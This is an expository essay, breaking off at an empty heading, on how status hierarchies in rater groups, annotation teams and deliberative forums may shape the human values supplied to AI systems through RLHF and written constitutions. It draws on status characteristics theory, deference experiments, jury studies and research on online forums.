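# Status hierarchies in groups that supply human input for AI values

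## How groups of people supply values to AI systems

Companies that build AI chatbots depend on people to tell them which answers are good and which principles the software should follow. Some of these people work alone, while others meet and argue, vote on one another's proposals, or settle disputed ratings with a colleague. Groups that interact in these ways can develop a status hierarchy, a stable ranking in which some members talk more, are listened to more, and are more respected than the rest. If the ranking influences the group's answer, what goes into the AI as the view of "the public" or "the raters" may be the view of only a few members.

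### Ratings and constitutions

Human judgement reaches a model by two main routes. The older one is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model produces two answers to the same question and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such picks to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard formula, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a two-point lead means that about 88 people in 100 should prefer A. As the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, developers use recorded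 choices because nobody can write human preferences down as a formula for a computer to optimise.

The other route is a constitution, meaning a written list of principles for training or guiding a model. The AI does much of the rating itself, using the list as its reference. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls this method Constitutional AI. Anthropic has published one such list, *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), for its chatbot Claude. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses it directly in training, including to produce artificial training data and to rank responses.

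*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that people can understand and debate written principles much more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers, who are paid to rate answers. Using written principles therefore appeals to people who want the public involved. But *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) points out that research on this method typically takes the list of principles, or constitution, as given, which in practice may mean that a company board discussed and chose it. A board is also a small group with a status hierarchy, so status still plays a role when the public is excluded.

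Public groups have so far played a modest part in supplying values to AI systems. Major developers have clearly explored democratic methods, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports little sign that they have meaningfully adopted them. Ratings play a larger part, since alignment already usually relies on some form of human preference data.

### Six people and one rule

Suppose six people have a one-hour video call to draft a rule on when a chatbot may give medical advice. They are a surgeon, a school caretaker, a student, a bus driver, a retired accountant and a woman who cares for her disabled father. Before the call, each privately rates how freely the chatbot should give such advice, from 0 (never) to 10 (whenever someone asks). The surgeon marks 1, the accountant 5, the student and the driver 7, and the caretaker and the carer 8.

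Status is the esteem and presumed competence that others in a group grant a person. The surgeon probably arrives with high status because people widely associate the job with ability. This association makes occupation a status characteristic, like education, gender and race. The other five learn about the surgeon's occupation through status cues, which are anything that reveals or suggests a status characteristic, such as the "Dr" beside a name on the screen, an assured voice or the word "contraindicated". Cues can mislead, since a hospital administrator might have picked up the same vocabulary.

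Airtime is a member's share of the group's talk, measured in seconds, turns or words. If a surgeon in a six-person group speaks for 24 of the 60 minutes of discussion, her airtime is 40 per cent, compared with about 17 per cent each if the time were split evenly.

The caretaker wants the chatbot to answer questions at night, when the clinic is shut, but drops the point when the surgeon frowns at it. This is deference, which means giving up one's own view, in public or in private, because of who holds the other view. If the surgeon had changed the caretaker's mind with a fact, that would be persuasion, and an observer on the call might not be able to tell the difference. A private ballot afterwards helps somewhat. If the caretaker goes back to 8, the caretaker agreed only in public, but a 4 could reflect either persuasion or private deference.

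The last term is influence weight, the share of the group's final answer that comes from one member's starting view. If the group settles on 4 and the other five members have equal weights, the surgeon's weight is one half and theirs are one tenth each, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × (8 + 8 + 7 + 7 + 5) = 4. With equal influence, all six members would have a weight of one sixth and the answer would be 6, the average of their opening marks. A single meeting cannot establish these weights, since other combinations also produce a 4.

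The group has good reason to give the surgeon's views a large weight on drug interactions, since the surgeon presumably knows more about them than anyone else on the call. But how much risk an adult may run on a machine's advice is a question of value, on which the surgeon has the same standing as the bus driver. A rule on medical advice involves both kinds of question, so the group may defer to the surgeon on matters of value without noticing, because of the standing the surgeon has earned on matters of fact.

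### What participants learn about one another

Separate surveys and ratings are the simplest way to collect input, and they remove most of the effects of status within a group, because participants who know nothing of each other can't defer to each other. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), for example, 51 people compared two whole constitutions and another 50 rated individual principles, each person filling in a survey. Status from outside the process can still affect the answers, through the people who write the questions or through opinions that a respondent adopted from a doctor or a boss years earlier.

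A second method lets participants read one another's statements without meeting. On Polis, an online platform, people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements by other participants, and can add their own. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, used a version of Polis to gather principles from the American public. Participants can read a statement without seeing or hearing its writer, but its spelling and vocabulary are still cues to the writer's education, for participants and organisers alike. Huang and colleagues rewrote unclear statements where they could and removed the rest. The process had a thousand voters, but two people split the remaining statements into distinct ideas, discussing their disagreements until they reached consensus.

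In some designs, an AI mediates between group members. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Habermas Machine, a system that takes in each participant's written opinion and drafts statements on which the group might agree. The participants rank the drafts and criticise the winner, and the system revises it. Because each draft blends the participants' opinions, it should carry fewer traces of any one author than a statement on Polis does.

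Live discussion, by text or video, reveals status cues all at once. Video shows faces, accents and the room behind the speaker, while text chat still shows names or nicknames, phrasing and typing speed. Speaking time is also scarce in a way that votes are not, because only one person can talk at a time. Voice-only discussion hides faces but still reveals accents. *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality* (Siu, 2017) describes online forums of this kind, in which participants appeared on screen as icons and queued to speak.

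The last and least public case is the annotation team, which labels or rates data, including an AI's answers, for training or testing. Annotators may work alone at first, in which case status can start to matter when two of them disagree and the team adjudicates, either by talking it out or by having a senior person decide. Colleagues may know far more about each other than strangers in a forum do, such as who has the higher job grade and who has a say over the next contract. The agreed label then enters the training data as a choice of A over B, with no record of whether the junior annotator was persuaded or gave way.

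Isolating participants removes many of these openings, but it also stops them from learning from each other. If they answer a questionnaire alone, the caretaker never hears about drug interactions and the surgeon never hears about the clinic that is shut at night. Tessler and colleagues explain the value of discussion with a "trilemma" that they take from the political scientist James Fishkin. A democratic process should count everyone equally, include as many people as possible, and have them think the issue through, but these aims conflict. A mass vote is equal and inclusive but involves little deliberation, meaning discussion organised so that participants weigh reasons and evidence before they give a view. Structured forums offer deliberation and aim at an equal voice, but are hard to scale up.

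### Invited, heard, followed

The complaint that a group "did not represent people like us" can be about at least three things: who was invited, who was heard once the discussion began, or whose view the result follows. These problems have different causes, and fixing one may not fix the others.

The most familiar problem is who gets invited. Deliberative forums take time, and Tessler and colleagues note that groups with more time, or with better knowledge of how the process works, can end up over-represented. Organisers can respond with better sampling and with payment. Yet people who are invited may still not be heard. Deveaux, in *Effective Deliberative Inclusion of Women*, writes that inequalities elsewhere in people's lives affect whether they are "included, or heard", which treats the two as distinct. In *Rethinking the Public Sphere* (1990), the philosopher Nancy Fraser had already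 made this distinction, separating formal permission to take part from taking part as a peer. Fraser argues that informal barriers to taking part as a peer can survive long after the law allows everyone to participate.

Speaking time also does not reliably indicate influence. The bus driver could talk for twenty minutes without persuading anyone, while someone with high standing might settle the matter with a single sentence near the end. Siu remarks that the most powerful person in a meeting often speaks least. The division of speaking time, whether equal or not, therefore does not prove how influence was divided. A better sample changes who is in the room, but not how status affects who gets a hearing there and whose view prevails.

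### The critics of reasoned talk, and a reply

Political theorists were debating how status affects group discussion long before anyone asked the public to write rules for a chatbot. Deliberative democracy is the idea that citizens should settle public questions by exchanging reasons as equals. Lynn Sanders, Iris Marion Young and Nancy Fraser all objected that the exchange itself favours people who are already privileged.

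In a 1997 article, *Against Deliberation*, which the civic-studies teacher Peter Levine excerpts at length, Sanders argued that deliberation calls for talk that is "rational, contained, and oriented to a shared problem". Citizens who are better at talking this way appear to be behaving democratically before the discussion has started, while impassioned or openly self-interested speech looks out of order. Sanders thought that training everyone to argue well would not solve this, because the deeper problem lies with the listeners, and some people may go unheard however good their reasons are. Sanders wrote that "one cannot counter a pernicious group dynamic with a good reason," since prejudice does not show up in a meeting as a bad argument that someone could rebut.

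As Siu summarises Young's complaint about style, discussions tend to reward assertive and confrontational speech over tentative or conciliatory speech, which favours men in most real settings. They also discount people who argue by telling stories. On the six-person call, the surgeon cites complication rates and the carer describes one bad night with her father. Both are giving reasons, but only the surgeon's sounds like one. According to Scudder (2015), Young and Sanders both argue that a rule admitting only rational argument is presented as neutral but favours those in power.

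Fraser challenges an assumption on which the whole ideal rests, which she finds in the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of the early modern "public sphere". Participants there were supposed to set aside their differences in birth and fortune and speak "as if" they were equals. Fraser replies that pretending to be equal does not make people equal. The manners that governed such discussion were marks of rank, and ignoring an inequality that everyone can still perceive usually helps the dominant group. She quotes the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who writes that people with less power can be "heard to say 'yes' when what they have said is 'no.'" Fraser concludes that groups should usually discuss inequality openly, and that subordinated groups need arenas of their own in which to work out what they think. In her view, real parity also requires getting rid of systemic inequality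 in the wider society, which is beyond the power of a meeting organiser.

One reply is that the critics are partly wrong about whom reason-giving favors. Levine grants that the privileged are often good at giving reasons, or can hire people who are. But feeling no need to give reasons is also a mark of privilege, and ordinary people have long demanded them from rulers who would rather not supply them. A norm that everybody must explain themselves applies to the surgeon too, so it helps against people who say "because I said so". It does not answer Sanders's harder point about listeners, and Levine accepts that the worry stands in settings such as juries.

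The more direct reply comes from Siu, who treats the critics' claim as a factual prediction and argues that it depends on how organisers run the discussion. Siu is hardly a neutral party, having worked at the Stanford centre that studies Deliberative Polls. In a Deliberative Poll a sample of people answers a survey, discusses balanced material in small groups, questions experts, and answers the survey again in private. Siu credits several features of the design:

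- Selection is closer to random than in most forums, which tend to attract activists and the extremely interested.
- Participants receive briefing material in advance that both sides of the issue have accepted, so the better-informed start with less of an advantage.
- Experts from both sides answer questions, and the small groups spend part of their time preparing those questions together, before members are likely to confront one another.
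- Moderators have explicit training in drawing out everyone's opinion and keeping the tone courteous.

Siu suggests that the moderators may matter most. If so, the group would still hear the caretaker's point about the clinic even if the surgeon frowned, because a moderator would have the job of asking for it.

Fraser doubts that people can ever deliberate as true peers inside an unequal society, while Siu claims that good structure can, to some degree, cancel the expected patterns in who talks and whose opinion wins. Both could be right about the same meeting. People might speak for equal amounts of time and the result might favour nobody in particular, while the carer still had to turn her story into a statistic before it counted. Fraser would call that a failure to let her speak in her own voice. Siu's reply also covers only discussions with the listed features. Two annotators settling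 a label over chat may have no agreed briefing, no opposing experts and no moderator.

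## How status cues turn into expectations of competence

When the caretaker on the six-person call drops a point because the surgeon frowns, the caretaker is probably guessing that the surgeon knows better. Sociologists call this a performance expectation, a member's often unstated guess about how useful another member's contributions will be. Status characteristics theory is an account of where these guesses come from and how they affect a discussion. *Status characteristics and expectation states* (Berger, Cohen and Zelditch, 1965) first stated the theory, and the version now in use dates from a 1977 book by Joseph Berger and three co-authors.

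The theory grew out of Robert Bales's studies, in the early 1950s, of groups of strangers who were as alike in social standing as possible. Some members still came to talk more than others, and largely the same members won more approval and got their way more often. When members differed in standing from the start, a similar ranking appeared almost at once and matched their ranking outside the group. Berger, Rosenholtz and Zelditch (1980), in *Status Organizing Processes*, report that researchers found this pattern for age, sex, race, occupation, education and rank within an organisation, even where the difference had no established connection with the task. The effect was weaker when members already knew each other well, so it may be stronger in a forum of strangers than in a team of annotators who have shared an office for a year.

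### From a cue to a guess about ability

Expectations of competence begin with status cues, which *Testing the Strict Dependence Argument* (Burrill, 2018) sorts in two ways. First, a cue can be a deliberate claim ("I earned a PhD in this area") or something given off unintentionally, such as an accent. Second, it can carry information about what type of person someone is or how well they are coping with the task. If a bus driver in the group says "I'm not sure how this works", the others learn nothing about the driver's job but may expect less from the driver's next suggestion. A nickname in a text chat can therefore hide someone's job title without hiding their hesitation.

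Cues reveal status characteristics, which the theory divides into specific and diffuse. A specific characteristic, such as reading ability or legal training, comes with expectations about particular tasks. A diffuse characteristic, such as gender or race, also comes with an expectation about general ability, so people can apply it to almost any task. The surgeon's occupation acts as both, because it implies knowledge of drug interactions and suggests general intelligence. These beliefs are shared across the wider society and need not be true. The people they disadvantage usually hold them too, so the caretaker may expect less of their own ideas.

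A characteristic has an effect only once it is salient, meaning that members use it to make sense of their situation. It becomes salient if members differ on it or see a connection between it and the task. Six men drafting a rule on medical advice may never think about gender, but if a woman joins them, gender becomes salient even though the task is the same. Status in this theory is relative to whoever else is present, so a student who says little around a surgeon may talk freely among other students.

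Members then treat the salient characteristic as relevant to the task unless something shows that it isn't. Berger and colleagues call this step the "burden of proof", since the burden falls on whoever thinks the characteristic is irrelevant. This would explain how the surgeon's standing on medical facts can carry over to the question of how much risk an adult may run, since nobody on the call is likely to say that surgical training gives no special insight into that question. *Status Characteristics and Performance Expectations* (2002) argues that the assumption of relevance is inconsistent with the theory's idea of a general expectation, and proposes a reformulation that gives competing predictions for many situations.

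Once members have formed expectations, they act on them. They ask the surgeon more questions, or just look at the surgeon when they want an answer, so the surgeon makes more suggestions. They also praise those suggestions more, and when two people disagree, the one expected to be less competent tends to yield. This looks like evidence that the expectations were right. The caretaker seems to have had little to say, but nobody asked. Expectations also persist when people come and go, since members fit newcomers into the existing ranking.

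The evidence for some of these links is patchier than the account suggests. Burrill describes a 1985 experiment by Ridgeway, Berger and Smith in which status predicted how long people held a partner's gaze and how quickly they answered, but not how loudly they spoke. Burrill then tested whether the same person would hesitate more or less after moving to a partner of different status. Participants who began with low expectations of themselves took longer over their initial choices, though not their final ones, and changing the partner did not change response times as predicted. The experiment may not have created strong expectations, a possibility Burrill examines, so these results are weak evidence against the theory, but they are still a reason not to infer people's status from how long they pause.

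### The arithmetic of expectations

The theory has a mathematical form, in which chains of belief connect each person to success or failure at the task. Suppose the surgeon's occupation is a purely diffuse advantage, with no known bearing on the question. One chain has four links, running from the surgeon to a prestigious occupation, then to general ability, then to ability at this task, and then to success. Another has five because it also passes through the opposite of a prestigious occupation, which people connect with failure, and this chain counts in the surgeon's favour because the surgeon is the opposite of someone likely to fail.

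Longer chains give weaker expectations. Burrill uses a function that Fisek proposed in 1992 for the strength f of a path with i links:

f(i) = 1 − exp(−2.618^(2−i))

This gives 0.632 for two links, 0.317 for three, 0.136 for four and 0.054 for five. Paths that point the same way combine by a rule that stops the total from reaching 1:

e = 1 − (1 − f(4)) × (1 − f(5)) = 1 − 0.864 × 0.946 ≈ 0.18

The surgeon's expectation value is therefore about +0.18. The bus driver holds the less valued state of the same characteristic, so the driver's value is about −0.18. The surgeon's expectation advantage over the driver is the difference between the two, or 0.366 when calculated from the unrounded values.

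Suppose the surgeon also has a second diffuse advantage, such as more education. The same rule, now with four helpful paths, gives e ≈ 0.33, so the second advantage adds 0.15, compared with 0.18 for the first. When characteristics point in opposite directions, the model computes a positive total and a negative total, then adds them. Suppose instead that the surgeon is a woman and the driver a man, in a society that expects more of men. If neither occupation nor gender has any known bearing on the task, the two characteristics cancel exactly and the model gives neither person an advantage.

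Direct relevance raises expectations far more than an extra diffuse advantage does. If the task is to spot dangerous drug combinations, and the surgeon visibly has that ability, the paths have only two and three links and e rises to about 0.75. That is roughly four times the value when occupation signals only general cleverness. In the model, members can therefore weigh actual expertise heavily, but they also give some weight to an irrelevant advantage unless somebody has broken its connection to the task.

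A last formula turns expectations into behaviour:

P(S) = m + q(e_self − e_other)

P(S) is the probability that a person stays with an initial answer after a partner disagrees. The constant m is the value of P(S) when neither person has an advantage, and q measures how strongly expectations shift P(S). Researchers have to estimate both m and q from experiments.

### The two-person experiment

Most of the numbers come from one standard procedure. The participant cannot talk to the partner and knows only a few facts about them, including the one that signals status. In each round, the participant judges, for example, which of two black-and-white panels contains more white, sees the partner's supposed choice, and then makes a final choice. There are usually about 25 rounds. The experimenters control the partner's choices so that the two disagree on most rounds, and they count how often the participant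 keeps their initial choice. The partner never gives a reason, so an argument cannot be what persuades a participant to switch.

In *Status Characteristics and Social Interaction* (1972), Berger, Cohen and Zelditch ran a version with 180 Air Force sergeants. Sergeants who believed their partner was a commissioned officer formed low expectations of themselves, while those who believed their partner was an airman formed high ones, even though the panels had nothing to do with military rank.

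The size of the effect depends on how researchers run the experiment. Kalkhoff and Thye (2006), in *Expectation States Theory and Research*, pooled 26 experiments and found that supposedly unimportant details, such as the use of video or computers, altered the results. Thye and Kalkhoff (2009), in *Seeing the Forest Through the Trees*, expanded the set to 28 experiments with about 3,200 participants. The table gives simple averages of the m and q values they list for each setting. The last column applies the formula to a single diffuse difference and shows how much more often the advantaged person would keep their initial answer than the disadvantaged person would.

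| Setting | Experiments | Average m | Average q | Gap from one diffuse difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (Berger's original) | 18 | 0.66 | 0.096 | 7 percentage points |
| Video (introductions over closed-circuit television) | 6 | 0.61 | 0.147 | 11 percentage points |
| Computer | 4 | 0.53 | 0.046 | 3 percentage points |

Across all 28, m averages about 0.63 and q about 0.10. With those values, a person with one diffuse advantage keeps the original answer in 67 per cent of disagreements, and a person with one diffuse disadvantage in 59 per cent. People would switch 37 per cent of the time even with an equal partner, so most of the yielding in these experiments has nothing to do with status. A single diffuse difference moves it by only about four points in either direction. For an ability that bears directly on the task, the same formula gives 78 per cent against 48, a much larger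 gap.

Thye and Kalkhoff found that the differences in q between settings remained after they controlled for the number of rounds, sample size and the share of participants excluded. But only four experiments used the computer setting, all from a small circle of researchers, so the table is weak evidence that video strengthens status effects or that text reduces them. Participants also learned their partner's status in every setting, so the computer experiments did not test the effect of hiding who someone is. Much of the variation remained unexplained, with q ranging from 0.005 in one experiment to 0.220 in another.

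Researchers discard data from participants who don't believe the set-up, don't care about the task or don't take their partner into account. In one experiment they discarded half the participants' data. Thye and Kalkhoff found that m was nearly three percentage points lower for every additional tenth of the sample excluded. Presumably the excluded participants were the stubborn ones. A public panel on AI keeps its stubborn members, so people there may hold their ground more often than the laboratory averages suggest. The exclusion rate made no detectable difference to q, the part of the formula that concerns status.

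### Do questions of value count?

All 28 experiments used tasks that appear to have a right answer. Thye and Kalkhoff included only tests of contrast, spatial judgement, relational ability and "meaning insight". None of the experiments measured how people defer to each other on questions such as how freely a chatbot should give medical advice. Whether the theory covers such questions depends on its scope conditions, the circumstances in which its proponents expect it to hold.

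Researchers word these conditions differently. Berger and colleagues require a goal, "some idea" of the difference between success and failure, and a belief that members' contributions affect which one occurs. Members must also see themselves as jointly responsible for a collective decision. Barnum, McLeer and Markovsky (2016), in *Status Characteristics and Self-Categorization*, are stricter about the task, requiring members to believe that it has a correct solution. Members must also think it necessary and legitimate to consider others' suggestions.

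Many people believe that moral questions have no correct answer. Someone who sees chatbot rules as a matter of personal conviction has little reason to look for the person on the call who is most likely to be right, and might listen politely to the surgeon and mark 8 anyway. Berger and colleagues also note that rankings become more pronounced and more stable as a group focuses more on a collective task, which suggests that rankings are less pronounced when people are only airing opinions.

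The looser wording, however, covers most drafting groups. A group with an hour to write a rule can fail by reaching no agreement, producing something too vague to use, or writing a rule that gets somebody hurt. Members don't need a theory of moral truth to think that some of them will be better at avoiding these outcomes. Berger and colleagues also define a status characteristic as carrying moral expectations as well as expectations of performance, so members could expect a doctor to have sounder moral judgement as well as sounder facts. A rule on medical advice also mixes facts with values, so a group that was deferring to the surgeon about drug interactions would have to notice when the discussion moved to values to avoid deferring there too.

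The form of the process probably matters at least as much as the topic. Two annotators who must settle on one label for a disputed answer are jointly responsible for it, and instructions to find the *better* answer imply that one exists. Such annotators fit even the strict conditions fairly well. Participants in a Deliberative Poll give their final views in private questionnaires and never have to agree on them, so those views do not meet the condition of a collective decision, though the questions they prepare together for the experts do. People voting alone on Polis fit the conditions even less well. The theory makes no prediction about processes outside its scope, so status might still affect their results in some other way.

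An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could keep the standard procedure, including the variation in the partner's status, but replace the panels with pairs of chatbot answers to a moral question. They would tell half the participants that one answer in each pair is correct and the other half that the choice is a matter of opinion. If the status gap in P(S) disappeared among participants told it was a matter of opinion, the strict condition would be right, and the theory would explain little about purely moral disagreements. If the gap were similar in both groups, the theory would apply more widely than its stricter wording allows. Researchers would also need to ask participants afterwards whether they believed what they were told, because one line of instructions is unlikely to change anyone's view of ethics.

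### Other reasons for giving way

The caretaker may have gone quiet because the frown was intimidating, which has little to do with expectations of competence. Dominance behaviour, such as interrupting or glaring, can make people comply without making them think any better of the person doing it. Intimidation cannot fully explain deference, since a higher-status partner has more influence even when unseen and only registering choices. But the two-person experiment excludes live confrontation, so it cannot measure how much intimidation adds in a real meeting.

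Openly seeking status can also backfire. *Be careful what you wish for* (2024) gave participants descriptions of a hard-working person, varying whether the motive was a desire for status or for achievement. It concludes that people grant less status to those who seem to want it. Assertive behaviour may work better when others go along with it, because their agreement looks like a sign of ability. *Behavior, Expectations and Status* (Webster and Rashotte, 2010) reports a ten-condition experiment that controlled both partners' status and how they behaved towards each other. Predictions from a model that combines status and behaviour accounted for about 72 per cent of the variation in the results, with a closer fit for women than for men. This matters for anonymous processes, because a ranking can form from behaviour even when participants don't know each other's identities.

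Shared identity is a more serious rival explanation on questions of value. Self-categorization theory, from British social psychology, assumes that people who are unsure look to members of their own group, whose opinions they regard as interchangeable with their own. The most influential person is then whoever best typifies the group. On the call, the caretaker and the driver would both lean towards the surgeon if status alone were at work, but towards each other if identity were at work and they saw themselves as working people facing a professional.

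Barnum and colleagues combine the theories to predict that each subgroup will develop its own hierarchy, in which a typical member may have as much influence as someone with high status, or more. They offer this as a proposal to be tested, and they gave typicality and status equal weight only to simplify, because they had no evidence that either matters more. If they are right, an organiser who looks only for deference to professionals could miss a second ranking among everyone else, perhaps with the most outspoken carer at the top.

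The most difficult alternative explanation is that the surgeon knows more, in which case deferring is sensible. In the laboratory, experimenters avoid this problem by assigning the status difference at random and scripting the partner's choices, so a "higher-status" partner is no better at judging panels than a "lower-status" one. In ordinary groups, status and knowledge are hard to separate. The best available check is whether people defer to the surgeon only on matters the surgeon knows more about. If they follow the surgeon on which drugs are dangerous together but decide for themselves how much risk an adult may run, knowledge is enough to explain the deference. If they follow the surgeon on both, either the surgeon's status has carried over to the question of risk or the surgeon also made a good argument about it. Telling these apart requires a record of what the surgeon said.

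## Who speaks and who is believed

A record of what the surgeon said would help separate the effect of a good argument from the effect of high rank, but participants in the standard two-person experiment don't speak. Other researchers have studied groups that do talk, including juries, village assemblies, online forums and small teams. None of these groups advised an AI company, so applying the results to a panel on chatbot rules is an inference. Juries are probably the closest match because jurors are strangers who must agree on an answer, often to a question that mixes facts with a judgement about what someone deserves.

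### Talk in the jury room

Researchers can seldom listen to real juries. When a team taped several deliberations in a federal court in 1955, there was strong protest, according to Devine's *Jury Decision Making*, and experiments with mock juries followed. For the Chicago Jury Project, Fred Strodtbeck and colleagues had people from real jury rolls deliberate on realistic cases. *Representation through Participation* (Cornwell and Hans, 2011) summarises the project's findings that jurors varied widely in how much they took part and that the most active tended to be upper-class men with high-status jobs. The finding that men took part more came from a civil case. Other researchers who tried to repeat the work with a criminal case gave conflicting reports of how much men and women took part, according to the review *Jury Research in America*.

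Later mock-jury studies mostly found that men talk more than women. *Gender Dynamics and Jury Deliberations* (Marder, 1987) concluded from this research that women took part significantly less. Cornwell and Hans also cite a rare project that taped real civil juries in Arizona, where men again spoke more.

Their own study is much larger, and its results are more mixed. They analysed questionnaires from 2,189 jurors who had served on 302 juries in serious criminal trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. Each juror rated how much they had participated, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("a great deal"). Jurors with a high-school education or less rated themselves 0.23 points lower than those with postgraduate study, and jurors who had left college without a degree rated themselves 0.26 points lower. Gender made no difference overall, but women in Los Angeles reported participating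 less than men, mainly because Asian American women there averaged 4.66 and Asian American men 5.65.

Black jurors rated their own participation 0.40 points higher than white jurors did, after adjusting for age and education, which is the opposite of what status characteristics theory would predict. The gap was wider when the defendant was Black but also appeared in other cases, and the number of minority jurors made no difference.

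These are self-ratings, and people presumably judge their participation against what they expected of themselves. A juror who had planned to sit quietly might call six remarks "a great deal", while a lawyer might call them very little. Self-ratings would then understate a status gap in actual speaking time. Nearly 85 per cent of jurors also chose one of the top three points on the scale, which leaves little room for differences to show. I would therefore trust the tapes over the questionnaires on how much men and women talk, although the tapes cover far fewer juries.

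Status also affects who speaks through the choice of foreperson, the juror who chairs the jury. Forepersons talk more than other jurors, who see them as more influential. *University Study Examines How Racial Bias Seeps Into Jury Deliberations* (Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, 2015) describes 100 mock juries in which white men were the most likely to be elected foreperson and to argue forcefully. Feller, in a dissertation based on videos of 22 mock juries, also found that women and people of colour were underrepresented in the role. A panel that elects a chair in its first five minutes, when members know little about each other beyond status cues, may well show the same pattern.

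### Where the gap appears and where it doesn't

In 2019 Ramya Parthasarathy, Vijayendra Rao and Nethra Palaniswamy published a computer analysis of transcripts from village assemblies in southern India, where residents can question officials and ask for local improvements. Women were less likely than men to speak, set the agenda or get a relevant reply from an official. The last measure is useful because it separates being heard from having a turn to speak. The transcripts do not show why women got relevant replies less often. Officials may have taken women less seriously, or women may have raised problems that officials had less power to fix.

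The gap persists even among people in high office. British members of parliament enter a weekly lottery for the chance to question the prime minister in a noisy, male-dominated chamber. *Internal versus Institutional Barriers to Gender Equality* (Kumar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that women were 12 per cent less likely to enter than men who had joined parliament at the same time. Winning the lottery and asking a question did not close the gap, but changing the format to a smaller, quieter audience did, particularly by drawing in women with quieter voices. Some of the difference in airtime therefore arises when people decide whether to ask for a turn. Setting also matters on television panels. UMass Amherst (2025) describes a study in which women spoke less and were interrupted more when men dominated the panel.

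*Gender and Public Talk* (Polletta and Chen, 2013) provides the best counter-evidence. The study examined a 2002 online forum on rebuilding the World Trade Center site, in which 25 groups posted 8,017 messages over two weeks. Women's messages were as numerous and as long as men's. In the 12 groups that the researchers coded in detail, other members were as likely to engage seriously with a woman's opinion as with a man's. Women were more likely than men to back their opinions with stories instead of reasons, and they did not get fewer replies as a result, which counts against Young's complaint that people discount storytelling in discussions. Anonymity was not the cause, since participants had introduced themselves and could look up each other's biographies.

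Polletta and Chen think organised public forums have become "feminized". Many of the people who run them come from mostly female professions, and they encourage empathetic listening over adversarial argument. The equality held in the nine groups without a facilitator, so facilitators probably did not cause it. But a single forum cannot show what would have happened in a different kind of setting, and the people who signed up may have been unusually willing to speak.

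In their regressions, the results for class were less equal. Participants without a college degree wrote messages about 16 per cent shorter. People with incomes below $75,000 wrote messages about 15 per cent longer than richer participants, but the odds that somebody engaged seriously with their opinions were 29 per cent lower. The reply result is only just statistically significant by the usual test, and it is one of many the researchers estimated, so it could be chance. Still, an organiser who checked only gender and word counts would have missed it.

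### Do talkers become leaders?

People who talk more tend to be seen as leaders, according to research reviewed in *Who Gets the Floor?* (Drisdelle, 2026). The reviewed research also found that people gave talkativeness more weight than performance when judging who was fit to lead. Drisdelle's own work at York University in Canada includes five studies with 1,931 participants, but only the first measured how much people talked.

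In that study, 331 people ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. They then had 12 minutes to agree on a ranking in anonymous four-person text chats. Men typed roughly 18 more words than women (0.27 of a standard deviation), and the average was 104 words. With that gap, a randomly chosen man would type more than a randomly chosen woman about 58% of the time. Men and women did not differ detectably in how well they had done alone or how much they wanted to lead.

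Drisdelle measured leadership by how close the team's ranking came to each member's original one:

leadership = −(sum over the 15 items of |own rank − team's rank|)

A score of zero means the team adopted the member's list exactly. The average was −46, so a typical item ended up about three places from where a member had first put it. Members who typed more had higher scores, and in the analysis men's extra words accounted for a small part of their advantage (an indirect effect of −0.07 for women, in standardised units). But the overall gender difference in leadership was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

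The score also measures closeness, which is not quite the same as influence. Suppose the six people drafting the medical-advice rule settle on 6, the average of their opening marks. The accountant, the student and the driver each started one point away, so they would score as the leaders even if they had said nothing. A member who happened to know the right order for the moon items would also score well if the team worked it out independently. Drisdelle observed how much people typed rather than assigning it, so the study cannot establish that typing more caused anyone to get their way.

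The other four studies asked people how they would like to divide the talking in an imaginary team. In one, with 201 participants, 57 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men chose an equal word allowance over one that favoured the best performers. In a follow-up, both men and women preferred to favour the best performers. When Drisdelle added a hybrid, with an equal first round and extra contributions for skilled members afterwards, it was the most popular option with both. The hybrid would be hard to use for questions of value, since there is no answer key to identify the skilled members.

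People also seem to carry their talking habits from one conversation to the next. Zhang, Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2025), in *Time is On My Side*, analysed 1,594 video chats between pairs of strangers and found that speakers shared talking time in consistent ways across conversations, partly in line with age and gender. People preferred balanced conversations, especially when they were the one talking less. The pairs had nothing to decide, so the study offers evidence about how unequal talk feels but little evidence about who gets their way.

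### Scoring the quality of speech

Word counts don't distinguish a good point from a ramble, so some researchers score the quality of what people say. A common method is the Discourse Quality Index, in which coders rate contributions on criteria such as how well speakers justify their claims, whether they appeal to the common good, and how respectfully they treat others. In one version, the justification scale runs from 1 (no reasoning) to 6 (two or more logically linked reasons), and stories count as justification.

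In a study published in 2018, Marlène Gerber and colleagues applied the index to Europolis, a Deliberative Poll that brought together citizens from across the European Union. Working-class participants scored lower, mainly because they less often invoked a wider common good, such as the global economy. They did not particularly lack reasons for their views.

This may be a gap in reasoning or only in class style, depending on what an appeal to the common good adds. The carer on the six-person call might say, "Dad rang the surgery eleven times before anyone picked up," while the accountant might say that chatbot advice would "relieve pressure on the health service". They are making much the same point, but the accountant scores higher for naming a public benefit that the carer leaves listeners to infer. But reasoning well about a public rule includes thinking about people outside one's own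 family. Someone who thinks only of her father may overlook a patient whom the chatbot would harm.

There is some reason to suspect that the class gap in scores reflects style. Politicians score higher on the index than ordinary citizens, which may be because practice at public speaking raises the score or because politicians think more often about the public at large. Gerber and colleagues also found that participants changed their opinions more often when discussions contained rational justification, and the class gap was mainly in other parts of the index. A direct test would be to rewrite every contribution in the same register, keeping its claims and reasons, and have new coders score the results. If the gap vanished, style would explain it. Until someone does this, an organiser who used such scores to weight public comments would risk marking people down for sounding working-class.

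### Giving way and changing one's mind

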